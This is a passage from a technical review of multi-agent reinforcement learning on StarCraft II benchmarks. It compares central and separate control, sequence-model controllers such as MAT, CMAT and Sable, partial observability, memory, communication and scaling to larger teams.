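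Among the battles with published central results, COMA's average is ahead only in the Wraith battle, but there the training conditions favoured COMA. It trained on the battle it was tested on, five Wraiths against five. Usunier and colleagues' win rates of 70 and 74 percent come from controllers trained on 15 Wraiths against 17 and then tested on the smaller battle, as a footnote to Foerster and colleagues' table acknowledges.

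A smaller difference is that COMA's units received a command every 7 frames and the central controllers' units every 9, so COMA could react slightly faster. Foerster and colleagues note that tuning this interval can improve performance, but they kept a default value because they mainly wanted to compare COMA with their own baselines. Those comparisons are much better controlled than the one with the central controllers.

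### Choosing in sequence with a transformer

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, tested central and separate choice under SMAC's rules, so neither approach had attack-move. Their Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses the type of network that underlies large language models. An encoder reads all the units' observations and lets each unit's internal representation draw on the others'. A decoder then issues commands one unit at a time, much as a language model writes one word after another. Each command depends on all the observations and on the commands already issued.

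This is the same idea as the greedy MDP, with a different network and learning method. MAT learns with PPO and pools the units' limited views instead of reading the full state. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it needs centralised execution because no unit can choose without the others' observations and commands, though some papers describe it as a CTDE method.

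Wen and colleagues justify choosing in sequence with a result they call the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem. Let $Q(o, a^{1:m})$ be the expected future reward when the pooled observation is $o$, the first $m$ units have their commands, and the policy will draw the rest. With no commands fixed, this is just the value of the situation, $V(o)$. The advantage of a full joint action is then

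$$Q(o, a^{1:n}) - V(o) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big[\,Q(o, a^{1:m}) - Q(o, a^{1:m-1})\,\big].$$

The terms in the middle cancel, so the equation holds for any team and any order of units. Suppose three Marines can expect 6 points before any of them has a command. The expected score rises to 6.5 when Marine 1 targets a wounded enemy, to 8 when Marine 2 joins in, and to 8.4 when Marine 3 picks a different target. Their shares of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.4 add up to the total gain of 2.4. If every unit picks a command whose share is positive, given the commands already chosen, the joint action is better than average.

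Wen and colleagues compared MAT with MAPPO and MAT-Dec, two methods whose units choose separately. MAT-Dec keeps MAT's encoder as a central critic but replaces the decoder with a separate policy for each unit, which sees only that unit's own observation. They trained every method for the same number of steps in each of 15 SMAC battles, from 500,000 for the easiest to 20 million for the hardest. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for seven of the harder battles, with standard deviations in brackets. Wen and colleagues don't state how many training runs the figures come from.

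| Battle | Training steps | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v. 6 Marines | 10 million | 90.6 (4.4) | 83.1 (4.6) | 88.2 (6.2) |
| 8 Marines v. 9 Marines | 5 million | 100.0 (3.1) | 95.0 (4.6) | 93.8 (3.5) |
| 25 Marines v. 25 Marines | 2 million | 100.0 (1.3) | 86.9 (5.6) | 100.0 (2.7) |
| 27 Marines v. 30 Marines | 10 million | 100.0 (0.7) | 95.3 (2.2) | 93.1 (3.2) |
| Mixed force of 10 v. 12 | 10 million | 93.8 (2.6) | 91.2 (5.3) | 81.8 (10.1) |
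| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 10 million | 98.8 (1.3) | 93.8 (4.7) | 88.4 (5.7) |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 20 million | 96.5 (1.3) | 85.3 (7.5) | 84.3 (19.4) |

MAT had the highest win rate, or tied for it, in all 15 battles. This consistency is hard to attribute to chance, but the lead is small. MAT's win rate was on average 3.8 points higher than MAT-Dec's, and both won every game in five of the battles.

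The largest gap, 13 points with 25 Marines on each side, probably has little to do with joint choice. MAPPO's units also choose separately, and MAPPO won every game there, so the gap more likely comes from something in MAT-Dec's training. If we take the better of the two separate methods in each battle, MAT's average lead falls to 2.4 points, and it leads by more than 5 only in the last battle in the table. Picking the better of two noisy results slightly favours the separate policies, but one successful method is enough to show that separate policies can win a battle.

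Training details can matter far more than any of this. HAPPO, another method in the same comparison, trains separate policies without a shared network, and it won only 0.6 percent of games with 25 Marines. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared network, which would learn from 25 times as many examples because the Marines are interchangeable. The strength of the baseline also matters. MAPPO won 82 percent of the mixed battles in this comparison but 91 percent in Yu and colleagues' own tests. Using the higher figure would cut MAT's lead from 12 percentage points to about 3. The two tests may not have used the same version of the game, so this is only a rough check.

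The bigger problem is that MAT and MAT-Dec differ in more than how they choose actions. A MAT unit receives everyone's observations and a MAT-Dec unit only its own, so MAT's lead may come from seeing more. MAT also trains every unit on the same estimate of the joint advantage, while MAT-Dec uses a separate estimate for each unit. MAPPO differs from MAT in memory as well. Its units had a recurrent memory in 12 of the 15 battles, while MAT had none and read only the current observation, except in one battle where it saw the last four.

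### How much the sequence adds

Wen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of joint choice in a side experiment. They removed MAT's decoder, leaving an encoder that still pools all the observations but chooses every unit's command at once. They also tested a decoder-only version and one with recurrent networks in place of the transformer. The complete MAT did best, both on tasks with interchangeable units and on tasks with units of different types. This supports choosing commands in sequence, but the results are learning curves without win rates, and removing the decoder also makes the network smaller.

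Wen and colleagues state that MAT inherits HAPPO's guarantee that an update never makes the team worse. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* disputes this. HAPPO's guarantee requires each unit to update against the already updated policies of the units before it, and to learn from its own share of the advantage. MAT does neither, so its guarantee remains unproven.

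Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) use a small game in *Bridging MARL to SARL* to show what can go wrong when every unit learns from the same signal. Two units each have two commands, here called hold and charge. Unit 1 chooses first, and unit 2 sees its choice.

| | Unit 2 holds | Unit 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 holds** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unit 1 charges** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that early in training, unit 1 charges and unit 2, which hasn't learned to follow, holds. The team scores −100. MAT applies that result to both units, so unit 1 becomes less likely to charge even though the mistake was unit 2's. If unit 1 stops charging, unit 2 gets no more chances to learn the right reply, and the team ends up scoring 1 point instead of a possible 100.

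Zhao and colleagues call this incorrect credit assignment, but I would put it down mostly to noise.

In the table, charging is worth 0 on average and holding is worth ½ while unit 2 replies at random, so unit 1's correct share is −¼ for charging and +¼ for holding. MAT's signal has the same average because unit 2's good and bad replies cancel out. But each signal after a charge is close to +100 or −100, so a few unlucky games can hide the true difference of ½. Giving unit 1 its own share would remove that noise, though unit 1 would still slightly favour holding until unit 2 improved.

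In Zhao and colleagues' own method, the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), all the units choose their commands at once instead of one after another, so the order of the units cannot affect the result. The encoder also reads every unit's observation. The decoder then refines a single shared list of numbers, called the consensus, over several rounds, by default as many as there are units. Each unit chooses its command using its own encoded observation and the consensus. Zhao and colleagues train the whole network with ordinary single-agent PPO, as if one player were choosing a long list of commands.

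Zhao and colleagues argue that the consensus solves the problem in the small game, because a bad result then makes charging less likely only under that consensus. This is not fully convincing, because the game has one step and one observation. The network therefore produces the same consensus every time until training changes it, and a score of −100 still makes charging less likely under it. They do not claim that CMAT always finds the best joint action.

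CMAT was tested on three of the hardest SMAC battles (the mixed force of ten against twelve, the six Hydralisks, and the outnumbered Stalkers and Zealots), three robot-control tasks and three football tasks, with five training runs each. It was compared with methods including MAT, MAPPO and PMAT, a version of MAT that also learns the order in which units should choose. CMAT did best in most of the nine tasks. Fine-tuned versions did best in all nine, but they started from a fully trained CMAT and so had extra training. The results are again shown as curves, so it is difficult to say how many more battles CMAT won.

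CMAT's units never see each other's commands. The observations fully determine the consensus, and each unit then draws its command independently, as in BiCNet. If such a policy can match or beat MAT, choosing commands in sequence is probably not the main reason that central policies win. Pooling the units' observations and working from a shared plan may be enough, which fits the earlier argument that fully informed units lose nothing by acting separately when they follow the same plan. However, CMAT also uses a different network and training rule from MAT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing in sequence.

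### Central policies with a memory

MAT's lack of memory is a weakness when enemies can move out of every unit's sight. *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Sable, a central policy whose units also choose in sequence, in an order that is shuffled during training. Sable replaces the transformer's attention with retention, a related mechanism that carries a running summary of past observations from one step to the next and clears it when a battle ends.

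Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with MAT, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX in SMAX battles. They trained each method 10 times on each task, for 20 million steps each time. The probability that Sable would outperform each rival was between about 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 means no difference. Sable had an advantage, but the rivals still did better in a fair share of comparisons.

Sable got the best score in 34 of 45 tasks, but these cover six environments, only one of which is SMAX, and the gaps between methods can be much wider in the others. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, where rewards are rare, Sable collected 32.8 on average, MAT 25.7, MAPPO 17.4 and IPPO 10.5. The SMAX result also can't establish whether joint choice causes Sable's lead. Sable and MAT both choose actions in sequence, so that can't explain the gap between them. Sable's lead over MAPPO could come from the sequence, the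 pooled views or the network.

*Oryx* (Formanek et al., 2025) describes a later sequence model that learns from recorded play instead of new battles. It matched or beat the best earlier results on more than 80 percent of 65 datasets, some of them from SMAC. But the study compared it with other methods that learn from recordings, and tested how well they learn from fixed data, not whether choosing actions jointly works better than choosing them separately.

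### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies the view and the way of choosing independently while holding everything else fixed. In 2026, McAlinden and colleagues had most of what such a test needs, as they trained both a transformer of MAT's type and separate policies on the battle of eight Marines against nine. But they were studying critics, so they compared two critics within each method rather than comparing the methods with each other.

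A proper test would train four teams on the same battles. Two teams would pool their units' views, while each unit in the other two would have only its own view. In each pair, one team would choose all its commands simultaneously and the other would choose them in sequence, with each unit seeing the commands already issued.

The earlier example of two Marines shows what to expect. Only Marine A can see which of two enemies is wounded, and both must shoot that enemy to score. The table gives each team's best possible score and the methods that roughly correspond to that team.

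| | All units choose at once | Units choose in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Each unit has its own view** | ½ (MAPPO, MAT-Dec) | 1 if A chooses first, ½ if B does |
| **All views pooled** | 1 (CMAT, MAT without its decoder) | 1 (MAT, Sable) |

When units pool their views, both teams can in theory reach the same score. If the team that chooses in sequence still wins more battles, it must have learned more easily. That would be useful to know, because a learner that finds good policies more reliably is worth having.

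The top row is harder to interpret. If A chooses first and B sees A's command to shoot left, B learns where the wounded enemy is. Choosing in sequence therefore lets the units share some of what they see, even when their views aren't pooled. A gain in that row could come from better coordination or from this extra information. Changing the sequence in which the units choose would help to tell these apart, because the last unit sees every earlier command and the first sees none.

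The four teams would need the same list of commands, with attack-move available to all of them or to none. They would also need the same critic, reward, memory and number of training steps, networks of about the same size, and equal tuning effort. MAT-Dec would need changes before it could be used, because it learns from a different signal.

The experiment also needs more training runs than usual. In Wen and colleagues' results, the standard deviation for the separate policies is often around 5 points, and the gaps between methods are of a similar size. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably with that much noise takes about 16 runs per team, or 64 for each battle. Testing whether the benefit of choosing in sequence depends on the view takes about twice as many, because it compares two gaps. CMAT's comparison used five runs and Sable's used ten.

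The choice of battles also affects the comparison. MAT won at least 90 percent of games in all 15 of the SMAC battles that Wen and colleagues tried, and MAPPO or MAT-Dec was usually close behind, so a better way of choosing actions could raise the win rate only slightly. The four teams' results would probably differ more in battles against larger enemy forces, or in SMACv2, the 2022 revision of SMAC, which randomises units and starting positions.

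## Does seeing the whole battlefield win more battles?

Several studies change only what the units see. In theory, wider sight can't lower the best possible score, but how much it helps depends on the battle. For the two Marines facing one wounded enemy, more information doubled the score. In a SMAC battle it might add nothing, if each unit already sees enough to fight well.

### Winning without looking

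In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO and QMIX teams on SMAC in which each unit received only its own number and the current time step. Researchers call such a policy open-loop because nothing that happens in the battle feeds back into it. It amounts to a script in which, for example, Marine 3 attacks enemy 2 at step 12. The critic and the mixing network still received the global state during training.

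The blind teams did surprisingly well. With MAPPO, they matched sighted teams in four battles, including three Stalkers and five Zealots against the same force. They fell well behind with eight Marines against nine and 27 against 30, but still won often. Blind QMIX teams also did well with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, where the blind MAPPO team learned nothing. At least one method found a good blind policy in all but four of the 14 battles: five Marines against six, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, and the outnumbered Stalkers and Zealots.

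A script can work because SMAC starts each battle with the same units in similar places, against the same enemy program. If nothing in a battle were random, one fixed list of commands would be optimal, and how far the units could see would not matter.

The blind units probably still received some information about the enemy, though, because Ellis and colleagues write that they removed SMAC's legal-command mask only in a later test. A unit that always ranks "attack enemy 1" above moving would follow its script until the mask allowed that attack, and then open fire.

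Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's team value from the time step alone, with every feature of the battle hidden. The error peaked at about 15 percent of the average value and stayed between 5 and 10 percent for most of the battle. They take this as a sign that the value hardly depends on the observations. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the choice between two commands often depends on a small difference in value. In the earlier COMA example, a wasted shot was worth 7 and the average command 7.6, a gap of 8 percent that an error of 5 to 10 percent could hide.

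### Random armies

SMACv2 makes each battle different so that scripts stop working. It draws each team's units at random from three types of one race, because StarCraft II does not allow mixed races in a team. The enemy gets the same mix, plus some extra units when it outnumbers the learners. Starting positions are also random. In some battles the two sides mirror each other across the map, and in others the learners start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also replaces the fixed sight and attack ranges with each unit type's real ones, with a minimum attack range of 2.

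Blind policies could not learn to win any of these battles, so units now have to use what they see. They may not need to see the whole field, though. After 10 million training steps, MAPPO and IPPO had nearly the same win rates, so Ellis and colleagues suggest that MAPPO gains little from the global state. This comparison only tests the value of the global state during training, because units trained by either method act on their own views.

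*AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares teams that also differ in what they see during the battle. Its table includes MAT, whose units use everyone's observations, and three methods whose units each act on a local view, namely MAT-Dec, MAPPO and the paper's own AgentMixer. The figures are median win percentages after 10 million steps.

| SMACv2 battle | MAPPO | MAT-Dec | MAT (pooled views) | AgentMixer |
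|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v. 5 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 68 |
| Terran, 5 v. 5 | 48 | 45 | 63 | 71 |
| Zerg, 5 v. 5 | 48 | 51 | 48 | 66 |
| Protoss, 10 v. 10 | 40 | 52 | 32 | 47 |
| Terran, 10 v. 10 | 29 | 33 | 46 | 50 |
| Zerg, 10 v. 10 | 38 | 36 | 52 | 52 |
| Average | 42 | 45 | 49 | 59 |

MAT beat MAT-Dec in four of the six battles, by 4 points on average, but MAT's own results vary by 9 to 14 points between runs. Pooling the units' views may help a little, but the results are too noisy to be sure. AgentMixer's lead over MAT is clearer, even though its units see less during the battle. MAT must therefore have fallen well short of the best that a controller with pooled views could do.

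AgentMixer does use the full state in training. A network reads the state and all the units' policies, and adjusts the random part of the units' choices so that they explore together. Each unit's most likely command stays the one its own policy prefers, so the units can act without the extra network after training. The method avoids training a fully informed expert for the units to copy. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger of copying such an expert with two agents that must cross by one of two paths, each wide enough for two small agents or one large one. An expert that sees both agents' sizes sends two small agents down the shorter path. An agent that copies the expert but can't see the other's size learns to take the shorter path too, and gets stuck when the other agent is large.

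### Hiding an enemy from all but one unit

Ellis and colleagues argue that SMACv2 alone still doesn't test teamwork under hidden information. They call partial observability meaningful only when one unit sees something that matters to a teammate's choice and the teammate can neither see nor infer it. In SMAC, units can see farther than they can shoot and enemies start close together, so a unit that moves into firing range usually sees everything it needs.

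Their extended partial observability challenge creates this kind of hidden information. The first unit to see an enemy can see it whenever it is within sight range. Each teammate gets one random draw, with probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy too. If the draw fails, the teammate cannot see the enemy for the rest of the battle, even when standing beside it. With $p = 1$ the rule changes nothing, and with $p = 0$ only one unit can see each enemy. Six learning units fight five enemies, because in even battles the teams struggled too much with the basics for the choice of target to matter.

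Hiding the enemies made little difference until Ellis and colleagues also removed the legal-command mask. Teams with $p = 1$ then won nearly every game in several cases, while teams with $p = 0$ struggled to reach even a modest win rate. Teams with $p = 0.5$ did about as badly. QMIX's performance generally dropped less than MAPPO's.

Ellis and colleagues describe $p = 0$ as the setting where only the first unit to see an enemy can target it. If the other units couldn't fire at it, the test would remove firepower as well as information, and the gap would overstate the value of seeing enemies. The small gap with the mask in place suggests they could still fire, since a team that had lost most of its firepower should have done badly with the mask too.

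### What the legal commands give away

Ellis and colleagues attribute the mask's effect to learning. They argue that a unit can safely prefer attack commands all the time, because the game allows them only when they are possible. The mask also gives the unit information, which matters more as sight shrinks, because the mask depends on the attack range of 6 and not on sight. If a designer cuts the sight range from 9 to 3 and changes nothing else, three quarters of the area a unit can shoot into lies outside its view, but the mask still shows which enemies are there.

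With a sight range of 3, the Marine from the earlier example sees no enemies, but "attack enemy 1" is still a legal command when enemy 1 is at a distance of 5. Marines that stand close together receive almost the same list of legal targets, so they can focus their fire without seeing any enemies if each attacks the lowest-numbered enemy on the list. Memory can also help a Marine infer an enemy's direction. If enemy 1 becomes a legal target just after the Marine steps east, enemy 1 is probably to the east.

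The mask doesn't show an enemy's health or exact distance. A team that relies on it can't tell which enemies are wounded or how close a pursuing Zealot is, so it should still struggle to avoid overkill and to kite.

*GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this cut in sight range, from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only three percentage points. The test was in SMACv2 according to the text, but on the original SMAC tasks according to the graph's caption. Yang and colleagues conclude that the units' own observations still contain enough information. The mask could also explain the result, at least for ranged units. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a second run with the mask removed or shortened to match the sight range. Without the mask, however, units waste turns on impossible orders, as they did in the 2017 battles of Foerster and colleagues.

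### Guessing the hidden state

Since shortening the units' sight barely mattered, Yang and colleagues built a harder variant that removes enemy unit types and hit points from the units' observations. Every unit is then like Marine B, which can hit either enemy but can't tell which one is wounded, even with the mask.

GlobeDiff tries to reconstruct the global state from what the units observe. An ordinary network does this badly when several states fit the same observations. Suppose one of two enemy Marines has 10 hit points and the other 45, and a unit can't tell which is which. A network trained to minimise its squared error predicts 27.5 for both, which matches neither possible state. A unit that acts on this prediction has no reason to prefer either target.

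GlobeDiff instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, it takes a true global state $s$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$s^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha^k}\; s + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^k}\;\epsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha^k$ shrinks as the step number $k$ grows, so later steps contain less of the state and more noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy state, the step number and the observations $x$. During a battle, each unit starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, in five steps by default. The result is one complete guess at the state, which the unit's policy acts on.

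The network also receives a short list of 16 numbers, $z$, that selects one of the possible states. During training, one helper network computes $z$ from the observations and the true state. A second helper learns to produce similar values from the observations alone, and only this one runs in battle. The full training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(s^k, x, z, k)\big\|^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, s)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big),$$

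where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise, $q$ and $p$ are the two helpers, and the second term measures how much they disagree.

For the two enemies, a perfect diffusion model would output "left is wounded" half the time and "right is wounded" the other half. Both are possible states, but the unit would still pick the wrong enemy half the time. Yang and colleagues' error bound contains the term $4\,\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x)$, which measures how much the state can vary given the observations and remains however good the model is. Guessing the state adds no information, so it can only help a policy make better use of what the unit already has.

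The table gives percentage win rates on the harder variant. In the top three battles, each unit relied on its own recent observations, while in the others it used the whole team's.

| Battle, with enemy types and hit points hidden | GlobeDiff's input | MAPPO | GlobeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | own history | 12 | 47 |
| Mixed force of 10 v. 12 | own history | 27 | 49 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | own history | 20 | 28 |
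| Protoss, 5 v. 5 | all units' views | 21 | 38 |
| Zerg, 5 v. 5 | all units' views | 22 | 33 |
| Terran, 10 v. 11 | all units' views | 2 | 7 |

GlobeDiff gained 35 points in the Hydralisk battle although its units had no information that a policy with a good memory would lack, so the gain has to come from better learning. A MAPPO network with as many parameters won only 1 percent of the time there, so size alone doesn't explain it. Part of the gain may come from extra experience, because Yang and colleagues first train the diffusion model on recorded battles.

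Hiding types and hit points probably lowers the win rate a lot. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won 88 percent of the ordinary Hydralisk battles, compared with 12 percent here. But they tuned and trained their version separately, so the hidden information may not explain the whole difference.

### Memory helped in every SMAX battle

If local views already contain nearly everything, units should have little use for memory. But Tessera and colleagues found that memory significantly raised the return in all 12 SMAX battles, nine modelled on SMAC and three on SMACv2. Teammates' information also helped to predict a unit's actions in eight of the 12. Memory mattered in only 43 percent of all the scenarios they tested, but most of those come from other games.

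These findings conflict less with the sight tests than they seem to, because memory and sight give a unit different information. SMAC's observations apparently leave out weapon cooldown, so a Stalker has to remember its last shot to know when it can fire again, and extra sight would not help with that. Memory also lets a unit count steps. In the SMAC-style battles, which start the same way each time, a unit that can do this can follow a script like those that worked for Ellis and colleagues' blind teams. Scripts can't fully explain the benefit of memory, though, because memory also helped in the three random battles, where no script works.

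The figure of eight in 12 is harder to interpret. For two units $i$ and $j$, Tessera and colleagues estimate

$$\mathbb{I}\big(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t \,;\, A^j_t \,\big|\, \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t\big),$$

which is how much unit $i$'s history and current observation reveal about unit $j$'s next action, beyond what $j$'s own history and observation reveal. For separate policies, the exact value should be zero. Once we know everything that $j$'s policy reads, all that remains of its choice is a private random draw, and nothing that $i$ knows can predict that. A positive estimate must come from something the calculation misses. The estimates use limited samples and condensed histories, and the legal-command mask may affect the choice without being part of the recorded observation.

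To account for the sampling problem, Tessera and colleagues count a result as positive only if it exceeds the average from shuffled data. The measure seems to track something real. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the share of layouts with a positive result rose from 20 percent in the first version to 82 percent in a second that hides information from teammates. In SMAX, the share was 67 percent for both SMAC-style and SMACv2-style battles, so the redesign did not increase it. They also point out that their measures describe what trained policies do, not what a battle requires. A positive result therefore can't show that units need their teammates' information to win.

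One result conflicts with the finding by Ellis and colleagues that MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically in SMACv2. In the three random SMAX battles, MAPPO's median return was 0.15 to 0.37 higher than IPPO's, a gap nearly as large as the gain from memory, which was 0.21 to 0.46. The simulators and training settings differ, so the global state may help training in one simulator but not the other.

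### Programs that win on local sight

If a team wins nearly every battle using only what each unit can see, a view of the whole battlefield can hardly raise its win rate. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) produced such teams without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write ordinary programs to control the units. The model could read SMAC's source code, run up to 1,600 trial battles per scenario, and revise its program after seeing the results. It took no part in the final battles. Each unit ran its own copy of the program, using its local observation, its legal commands, its last command and whatever it had stored from earlier steps.

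The table compares the programs with QMIX teams trained for about two million steps. Each figure is an average win rate, in percent, over three runs.

| Battle | QMIX | Programs, source code available | Programs, no source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 Marines v. 9 Marines | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 6 | 100 | 93 |
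| 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 0 | 99 | 94 |

The programs' win rates come from the same 100-battle tests used to select the final versions, so they are slightly too high. Even so, a controller with the full state could gain at most about one percentage point over these programs in the last two rows, because no controller can win more than 100% of its battles. Limited sight is therefore not what makes those battles hard at a sight range of 9 and against this opponent. The win rates of trained networks could not have shown this.

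QMIX's 6 percent and 0 percent must then come from learning. Yu and colleagues' tuned QMIX won 83 and 84 percent of games in the same two battles with up to 10 million steps, so much of the shortfall here is due to training time. Rewards also matter. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the result of the battle, not the damage dealt, QMIX won no games in any of the four battles. New programs that the language model wrote under the same rule still won every game in three of the battles, and 56 percent with eight Marines against nine. The language model could work out from the rules what wins a battle, while QMIX had to win by chance before it could learn anything.

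The programs are also readable, so one can see how they manage with local views. In the outnumbered Stalker and Zealot battle, a Stalker retreats when the nearest visible Zealot is within 2.8. This threshold rises to 5.7 for the first few steps after the Stalker fires, so it backs away while its weapon reloads. The program does not receive the weapon's cooldown as an input, so it uses the time since the last shot instead. The Stalker retreats from all visible enemies, weighting the nearest most heavily.

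The Zealots follow a simpler rule. Each one scores every visible enemy Stalker by distance, health and shield, and targets the one with the lowest score. Zealots near each other compute similar scores, so they tend to choose the same target without messages or central command. In one recorded battle, all five attacked the same Stalker for ten steps and then switched to another together.

### Shorter and longer sight

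Zhang and colleagues also took the programs written for a sight range of 9 and ran them unchanged at 5 and 15. They then let the language model revise each program once, using the source code but no new battles. The table gives average win rates in percent, with standard deviations for QMIX in brackets.

| Battle | Sight | QMIX | Original program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 5 | 84 (26) | 93 | 96 |
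| | 9 | 70 (28) | 100 | – |
| | 15 | 66 (43) | 100 | 100 |
| 8 Marines v. 9 Marines | 5 | 95 (2) | 4 | 2 |
| | 9 | 95 (7) | 85 | – |
| | 15 | 97 (3) | 98 | 71 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 5 | 31 (54) | 6 | 34 |
| | 9 | 6 (5) | 100 | – |
| | 15 | 22 (37) | 100 | 100 |

In battles of eight Marines against nine, the program's win rate fell from 85 to 4 percent when its sight range shrank to 5, while QMIX's stayed at 95 percent. QMIX had the same observations, so a sight range of 5 must provide enough information to win at least 95 percent of these battles, and the program failed to use it.

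One likely reason is a fixed number in the code. SMAC reports distances as a fraction of their maximum, and the program that Zhang and colleagues print multiplies them by 9 to get the real distance. If SMAC scales by the current sight range, an enemy at a distance of 3 appears as 0.6 when sight is 5, and the program calculates its distance as 5.4. A Stalker would then retreat from a Zealot at a distance of about 1.6 instead of the intended 2.8. This is an inference from one program, and the program for the Marines may have failed differently. The revision could have corrected such a mistake, but it was made without running the program, and the Marines did no better after it. At a range of 15, the revision cut their win rate from 98 to 71 percent.

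The comparison also favours QMIX because it was almost certainly trained from scratch at each sight range. At a shorter range, its three runs averaged 31 percent with a standard deviation of 54, which is possible only if one run won 93 percent and the other two won nothing. At sight range 9, no run can have won more than about 12 percent, and a team that weak would hardly jump to 93 percent just because it saw less.

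In each of the three battles, some team with a sight range of 5 won at least 93 percent of its games, so a controller that sees the whole field could add at most seven points. The mask reaches slightly beyond this range, so the units may get some of their information from outside it. QMIX's win rate varied far more, from 0 to 93 percent with the same view, because of luck in training.

The table shows only one clear gain from wider sight. With eight Marines against nine, the original programs' win rate rose from 85 to 98 percent when their sight range increased from 9 to 15. One of the three programs had been much weaker than the others at 9, and it apparently caught up. QMIX had already reached 95 percent without the extra sight.

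These results may not hold on SMACv2. The best average win rate in Li and colleagues' comparison was 59 percent, so wider sight, better training or both could still raise it. If a program using only local views won nearly every SMACv2 battle, that would show that seeing the whole battlefield can add little to the win rate there too.

### Letting the units talk

Where hidden information does matter, a team can recover it by sending messages. A short message may be enough, as one bit was for the two Marines.

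In the outnumbered Stalker and Zealot battle, each unit's observation is a list of 136 numbers. Broadcasting the full list at 32 bits per number takes 4,352 bits per unit at each decision, while naming one of the nine enemies takes 4 bits. A unit that announces its target lets its teammates join in or avoid overkill with a message about a thousandth of the size, although they don't learn where the enemy is or how healthy it is.

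A message that arrives one decision late was useless to the two Marines because they fired only one volley, but it helps when an enemy takes several volleys to kill.

More information also makes the policy's input longer and harder to learn from. In the harder SMACv2 variant, Yang and colleagues gave MAPPO's units the observations of the whole team, and on some maps they did worse than units with only their own view. GlobeDiff received the same observations and did better than both on the hardest maps, so the observations contained useful information that the ordinary network couldn't extract. Yu and colleagues found much the same with critics that received every unit's observation joined end to end.

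Tessera and colleagues studied two small tasks with message channels of different widths, though neither is a battle. In one, two moving agents each see the other's goal and can send ten numbers at each step. In the other, a stationary speaker sees the goal, and a listener that can't see it receives only three numbers. With the narrow channel, the speaker's past actions and observations had far more influence on what the listener did next. Memory also raised the return by 14.8, compared with 6.5 in the other task. A listener with a narrow channel probably benefits from combining several messages over time. But the tasks differ in more than channel width, so they don't measure how much bandwidth a team needs.

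## How each approach copes with more units

The largest team in SMAC is 27 Marines, who fight 30 enemy Marines. Adding units increases the number of joint actions and the computation needed for each decision. The team may also need more practice battles, and the best possible plan may be harder to find. These effects grow at very different rates, but people arguing for central or separate control often treat them as one problem.

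### The count of joint actions

In the battle of 27 Marines against 30, Samvelyan and colleagues give each Marine 36 commands: four moves, stop, do nothing, and an attack on each of the 30 enemies. The team therefore has $36^{27}$, or about $10^{42}$, joint actions. Scoring them all at $10^{18}$ per second would take about 30 million billion years for one decision. Masking unavailable commands removes many of these joint actions, but while no enemy is in range each Marine can still move or stop, which leaves $5^{27}$, or about $7 \times 10^{18}$.

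Separate policies need at most $27 \times 36 = 972$ scores, and so does a central controller that chooses for one Marine at a time, as in the greedy MDP. The exponential number of joint actions therefore rules out only a central controller that scores each joint action separately.

Choosing commands one at a time still leaves a learning problem, because the network has to generalise across all the partial lists of commands it might face. There were 41,371 such lists with five Marines against five, and here there are about $3 \times 10^{40}$.

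### Time and memory for one decision

Methods that compute the same 972 scores can take very different amounts of time. Separate networks can all run at once, while choosing actions in sequence takes 27 steps.

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) also needs much more computation as units are added, because its attention compares every unit with every other. That makes 729 pairs for 27 units and more than a million for 1,024. Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, replaced MAT's attention with Mamba, a type of network that reads a list item by item and carries forward a summary of fixed size. They timed each method on SMACv2-style battles with increasing numbers of units. MAT's time per step grew roughly with the square of the number of units, while the times for the Mamba version and for MAPPO's separate policies grew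 in proportion to the number of units. The Mamba version matched or beat MAT's score on 18 of 21 tasks.

Sable, the central policy that uses retention instead of attention, has a similar advantage. Formanek et al. note that its computation during play grows in proportion to the number of agents but not with the length of the episode. Mahjoub et al. found that Sable ran up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT with teams of up to 512 agents. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 gigabytes available on their graphics processor, while Sable used about as much memory as independent PPO.

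| Way of choosing | Scores for 27 Marines | Choices that must wait for one another | Growth in time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
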